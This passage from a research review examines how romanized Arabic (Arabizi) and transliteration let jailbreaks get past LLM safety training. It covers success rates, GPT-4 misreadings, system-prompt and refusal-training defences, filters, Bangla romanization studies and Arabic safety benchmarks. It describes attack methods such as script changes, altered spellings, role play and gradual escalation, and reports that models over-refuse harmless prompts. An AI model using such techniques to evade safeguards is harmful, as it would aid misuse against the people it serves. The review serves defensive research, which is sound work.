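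The choice of measure may greatly affect the reported success rate. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested the same version of Llama 3.1 as the Minionese study but counted only answers that a classifier labelled unsafe. Its rate was no higher than 10.7% in any of the five non-English languages, including Yoruba, for which the Minionese figure was 100%. The different definitions of success may not explain the whole gap, because the two studies also used different prompts and judges.

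Some of the romanization results are also hard to explain. Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic already use Latin letters, so romanizing them should change little beyond accents, yet attack success rates on Qwen fell from 75% and 90% in ordinary translation to zero. Romanizing Russian, which uses Cyrillic, should have made attacks more successful, but on Qwen their success rate fell 48% below the English baseline. Yoruba was only 38% below it, which is inconsistent with the other results if Yoruba's rate was already zero. The researchers warn that translation errors may have affected the romanized prompts in particular. Problems in the conversion or scoring could also have contributed.

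The explanation is incomplete. If romanization hides a prompt's meaning so thoroughly that no sign of harm remains, the model may give a confused or innocent reply, but it should not be able to give a useful harmful one. To do that, it must recover enough of the meaning to help, while the signal of harm stays too weak to trigger a refusal. This better fits the researchers' other type of failure, which they associate mainly with ordinary translation.

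### How partial understanding leads to confusion or harm

GPT-4 could often read romanized Arabic, but not reliably. Al Ghanim and colleagues found wrong words in some of the prompts it had converted into Arabic script. It seemed to be replacing letters one by one without accounting for how the words sounded or which words normally occur together. In one test, it turned "fake news" into "job news". The two Arabic words look very similar in Latin letters without short vowels, roughly *mzyfh* for "fake" and *wzyfh* for "job".

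The effect of such an error depends on which word the model misreads. If it misreads the word that makes a request harmful, it answers a harmless question. If it misreads only the word that would normally trigger a refusal, it may still infer the request's aim from the rest of the sentence and give a harmful answer.

Human translators make similar errors. Zhang and colleagues found that in one of Deng and colleagues' prompts, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". It was one of six severe mistranslations among the prompts with the largest unexplained safety gaps. Such cases were rare, however, and translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in those gaps. Mechanical romanization may cause more errors than human translation, so the 1% figure may not apply to Arabizi.

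Whether a missed refusal leads to harm also depends on the model's ability. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) changed the language of a request but kept the English web page it referred to. In lower-resource languages, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters accepted harmful requests 30.3 percentage points more often than in English, and closed commercial models 31.8 points more often. Among the requests they accepted, the commercial models also gave harmful answers more often, but the smaller models did so less often, and many of their answers in lower-resource languages failed to carry out the task.

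Weaker understanding can reduce harm even when a model does not refuse. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested long role-play jailbreaks translated from English. When Llama 3.1 did not refuse, the harmfulness of its answers averaged 73 in English and 51 in other languages, on a scale of 0 to 100. The paper attributes the drop to the model following the role-play less well, though a length limit that cut off more of the non-English answers may have contributed.

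This matters for Minionese because Al Ghanim and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1, like Llama 2, struggled to understand Arabic even in its own script. If such a model rarely refuses, that could be mostly because it is confused. GPT-4, by contrast, understood enough to give some harmful answers.

The researchers could have tested this explanation by asking each model, in a separate conversation, to translate every romanized prompt. If harmful answers had clustered among prompts that the model translated correctly, the main problem would have been that it failed to refuse requests it understood. Clustering among prompts with one or two misread words would have supported the word-association hypothesis in a way that the copyright and Google replies cannot.

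## Defences tried and how later models respond

Al Ghanim and colleagues tried only one defence, which was to have GPT-4 translate the transliterated prompts. They did not use the translations to test what the model had understood. The defence came from three proposals for making models as safe in Latin letters as in Arabic script.

### Three proposals

The simplest proposal was to make the model convert romanized Arabic into standard Arabic before answering, because GPT-4 and Claude refused nearly all harmful requests written in standard Arabic. Al Ghanim and colleagues doubted that this would be enough. GPT-4 had responded to many romanized prompts by only converting or translating them, so they suspected that it was already converting prompts before answering and still giving harmful answers. But those responses don't show that GPT-4 had also converted the 63 transliterated prompts that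 it answered harmfully.

The researchers also considered adding Arabizi and transliteration to safety training, but objected that attackers could change the spelling again, which had already worked on Claude. The same objection applies to most kinds of training, including the kind they preferred.

"Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi" discusses adversarial training in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) as a defence. It argues that some harmful answers began with a faulty conversion, like the one that turned "fake news" into "job news", and that a model with a better grasp of sound and context would make fewer such errors. This argument supports teaching the model better Arabic rather than training it to resist attacks.

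The researchers wrote a system prompt (instructions that the provider or developer places before the user's message) and described it as making GPT-4 operate as if it had received adversarial training. They did not carry out any such training.

### The system prompt

The instructions told GPT-4 to identify whether the input was a language or another way of writing one, restore it to its usual form, translate it into English, and then answer in the original language. When translating, GPT-4 was also to use its knowledge of how the language sounds and which words normally occur together. Al Ghanim and colleagues ran the 520 transliterated prompts with these instructions, and again with a shorter version that left out that advice. The table gives the percentage of prompts with each outcome.

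| Outcome | No defence | Full system prompt | Without sound and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 12.12 | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Misunderstanding | 28.65 | 15.58 | 18.27 |
| Translation | 23.46 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Advice refusal | 22.50 | 33.46 | 26.15 |
| Direct refusal | 13.27 | 49.80 | 54 |

Harmful answers fell from 63 to 4. GPT-4 also misread fewer prompts, 81 instead of 149, so misreading does not explain the drop. Excluding misread prompts and bare translations, as in the earlier recalculation, the harmful share fell from 25.3% to 0.9%.

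The instructions did not mention harm or tell GPT-4 to refuse anything, and they ended by telling it to answer as well as it could. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 refused because the translated requests resembled requests it had learned to refuse, which fits the idea that its safety training had not covered transliteration. A comparison with equally long instructions that did not involve translation would have made this clearer.

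The result also supports the first proposal, converting the text to its usual form. The researchers had considered this conversion inadequate, but the test used it and added a translation into English. The test therefore provides more evidence about converting first than about adversarial training.

Comparing the two versions provides little evidence about the effect of the advice on sound and context. They differed by two harmful answers in 520, and the percentages for the shorter version add up to 99.57%, so about two responses are unaccounted for. The full version produced 14 fewer misunderstandings, but that is also a small difference for a single run.

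A bigger gap is that the researchers tried no harmless prompts. GPT-4 refused 83% of the harmful prompts with the full instructions, up from 36%, but a model that refused everything would score 100%. These figures don't show whether someone asking for a recipe in transliteration would have received better help or more refusals. The researchers also reported no results for Claude or for Arabizi. Arabizi with digits would have been a harder test, since GPT-4 misread 61% of those prompts without the defence. The 520 prompts also did not include the altered spellings that the researchers had raised as an objection to their second proposal.

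### Training models to refuse in standard Arabic

Zbib and colleagues later tested how far safety training in MSA carries over to Arabizi, using five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Two are Arabic-centred, ALLaM from Saudi Arabia and Fanar from Qatar. The other three, Llama 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5, are multilingual. The researchers used 210 harmful prompts and 520 harmless ones, including 270 on sensitive subjects, and put each prompt into five forms: MSA, Egyptian Arabic, Levantine Arabic, Arabizi, and Arabic with errors.

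They then trained the models further on harmful requests machine-translated into MSA and paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts each model refused, followed by the percentage of harmless prompts it refused.

| Model | MSA, before training | Arabizi, before training | Arabizi, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 94.8 / 10.8 | 70.0 / 45.0 | 74.8 / 43.3 |
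| Fanar 9B | 93.3 / 5.8 | 43.8 / 3.3 | 53.3 / 2.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.3 / 16.0 | 83.8 / 49.6 | 88.6 / 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.2 / 6.0 | 22.9 / 14.6 | 34.8 / 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 / 4.0 | 30.0 / 8.3 | 43.3 / 11.2 |

Before the extra training, Fanar and both Qwen models stopped refusing most harmful requests when they were written in Arabizi. ALLaM and Llama still refused most of them, but also refused almost half of the harmless ones, so their high scores partly reflect a tendency to refuse any Arabizi. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests shrank by more than half for all five models. In the smaller Qwen model, it fell from 80 percentage points to eight.

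The larger Qwen model refused 73.8% of the harmful prompts in Egyptian Arabic and 77.1% in Levantine, both written in Arabic script, compared with 30.0% in Arabizi.

The training worked fairly well on the kind of prompts it was meant for. On a separate test of 12,077 prompts, mostly in MSA, the trained models refused about 90% to 93% of harmful requests. They also refused 14% to 23% of harmless ones, which for Llama and both Qwen models was about twice the earlier rate or more. The helpful examples in the training mixture were essential. When Zbib and colleagues trained on refusals alone, ALLaM, Fanar and Llama refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps.

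In Arabizi, every model refused more harmful prompts after training, but none refused as many as 90% of them, and three refused fewer than 55%. Llama and ALLaM each refused only about ten more of the 210 harmful prompts. Llama's refusals of harmless prompts rose by more than its refusals of harmful ones, so it became more cautious but no better at telling the two apart.

Measurement error could easily produce a difference of that size. GPT-4o-mini wrote the Arabizi versions, and the automatic judge that labelled the responses was only 77.5% accurate on Arabizi. Human annotators agreed with each other on 75.0% of the Arabizi responses, well below their overall rate. The fall in Qwen's and Fanar's refusals is too large for measurement error to explain, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

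The experiment also measured only refusals, so it cannot show how many of the other responses were harmful. Only ten of the non-refusals that Zbib and colleagues sorted by hand came from Arabizi requests, too few for a separate breakdown. Qwen may have answered many harmful Arabizi requests or misread them.

These results weaken the case for relying on MSA alone, but they do not directly test the 2024 proposal. The models learned to refuse ordinary harmful requests, not attacks designed to get past their training. The researchers also did not train any model on Arabizi for comparison. They consider the lack of Arabizi examples a plausible reason for the poor transfer, but say they have not shown that it caused it.

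### Filters and romanized training data

Developers can also put a filter in front of a model, a separate classifier that blocks harmful prompts. This avoids retraining the model, but the filter must also be able to handle the spelling. Zbib and colleagues tried Llama Guard 3, a Meta filter that does not officially support Arabic, on their mostly MSA test. Before the extra training, the filter raised Fanar's refusals of harmful prompts from 74.7% to 82.2% and cut its refusals of harmless ones from 28.8% to 5.4%. After the training, four of the five models refused fewer harmful prompts with the filter than without it, which is hard to explain if a filter only adds refusals.

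The most detailed evidence on filters for romanized text comes from Bangla, which people also often type in Latin letters. *BanglaShield* (October 2026) took 10,245 prompts from earlier collections and put each into three forms: Bangla script, Latin letters, and Bangla mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. Six general-purpose language models then sorted the 2,049 test prompts into four levels, from safe to severe.

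On average, the models labelled 47.0% of the unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script and 63.4% in Latin letters. The change varied widely by model. The rate rose from 49.2% to 87.8% for Cohere's Command A+, but only from 47.4% to 49.1% for Google's Gemma 4.

Purpose-built filters were not reliably better. The share of unsafe prompts they missed rose from 32.7% to 60.4% for PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, and from 30.3% to 62.9% for IndicGuard, designed for Indian languages. For Llama Guard 3, the share fell from 57.3% to 51.8%.

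The researchers then trained their own, much smaller classifier (237 million parameters) and varied the forms in its training data. They scored it by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each of the four levels, then averages those scores. A perfect score is 100.

| Training data | Score on Bangla script | Score on Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 87.2 | 39.4 |
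| Latin letters only | 44.7 | 80.2 |
| All three forms | 87.8 | 84.4 |

The version trained on all three forms mislabelled only 0.4% of the unsafe romanized prompts as safe. This is the best available support for the second 2024 proposal, since romanized examples closed most of the gap that examples in the original script had left. However, the result is for another language and for a classifier that sorts prompts, while the proposal was to train the language model itself to refuse.

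The test was also easier than real use. One translation model produced the romanized text for both training and testing, and nobody checked it by hand, so the classifier may have learned that model's spelling patterns. Arabizi's varied spellings would be harder to cover. Most of the safe test prompts, 576 of 698, were product complaints that the researchers had turned into customer-service requests with fixed templates. The classifier labelled all of these correctly, but they look so unlike harmful requests that this result is weak evidence of how often it would block an ordinary question on a sensitive subject.

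At least one Arabic model was trained on Arabizi as part of its general training. *Jais 2* describes language data that covers Modern Standard Arabic, 17 dialects and Arabizi. The model's safety training used 116,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs, about 50,000 on general risks and 66,000 on sensitive regional subjects such as politics and human rights. The developers sorted these pairs by subject rather than spelling, so it is unclear whether any were in Arabizi.

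### Newer models and Arabic safety tests

Recent models give few unsafe answers on some Arabic tests. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had people write prompts in MSA and five dialects, and sent 500 harmful ones to seven models. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 0.2% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus to 4.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave three unsafe answers (0.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave ten (2.0%).

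The true rates of unsafe answers are probably higher. GPT-5.2 labelled the answers, and when a person relabelled 242 of them, the labels matched 77.7% of the time. GPT-5.2 tended to miss unsafe answers, so Zaghouani and colleagues call their rates conservative. The prompts were also ordinary questions with no added jailbreak technique.

Results from ASAS, the benchmark on which GPT-4o missed most of the unsafe answers, look far worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 68% of its answers rated safe, followed by ALLaM at 58% and GPT-4o at 54%. Abed and colleagues had specialists try to draw out the most harmful answer they could, using techniques such as role play, coded requests and gradual escalation. The specialists kept the prompt that worked best for each scenario.

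The ASAS figures show how models respond to prompts that people selected because they worked, so they overstate how often an average harmful request succeeds. The models were also older, from early 2025 or before, and their answers were rated by trained people rather than by a language model that tends to miss harm. Any of these differences could explain part of the contrast, but their effects cannot be separated using either study.

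The choice of judge alone can change which model appears safest. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tested three Arabic-centred models on 8,270 harmful prompts, each in MSA and five regional varieties, and had several automatic judges rate the same answers. Qwen3Guard rated 19.8% of the answers from one model, Karnak 1, as unsafe when borderline answers were included, while Llama Guard 4 rated 8.8% as unsafe and PolyGuard 0.8%. PolyGuard ranked Karnak the safest of the three models, but the other two judges ranked it the least safe. PolyGuard caught only 6.7% of the answers that humans had labelled unsafe.

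With Qwen3Guard as the judge, switching from MSA to a regional variety changed the average rate of unsafe answers by −1.6 to +5.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the variety. Dialect had an effect, as it did in the experiment by Zbib and colleagues, but a much smaller one than Arabizi had in that experiment.

None of these three benchmarks tests Arabizi. ASAS contains only MSA, and the other two add dialects but no text in Latin letters. Claude Sonnet 4.6's low rate therefore cannot show how it would respond to the same questions in Arabizi. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet had also looked safe in Arabic script.

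The Bangla experiment gives a rough idea of what such a test might find, because the researchers also had the six models answer the prompts. When the prompts were written in Latin letters instead of Bangla script, compliance with seriously harmful requests rose from 44.2% to 53.0% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 24.3% to 29.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It rose by three to four points for Gemma 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. But it fell from 32.0% to 17.8% for Command A+ and from 39.8% to 21.9% for TigerLLM, a model specialized in Bangla. Those two also did much worse on romanized prompts that deserved a helpful answer, so the researchers suspected that the two models had not understood the text. *BanglaShield* also cites an earlier South Asian benchmark, IndicJR, in which jailbreaks succeeded less often with romanized or mixed prompts when models had to answer in a fixed data format.
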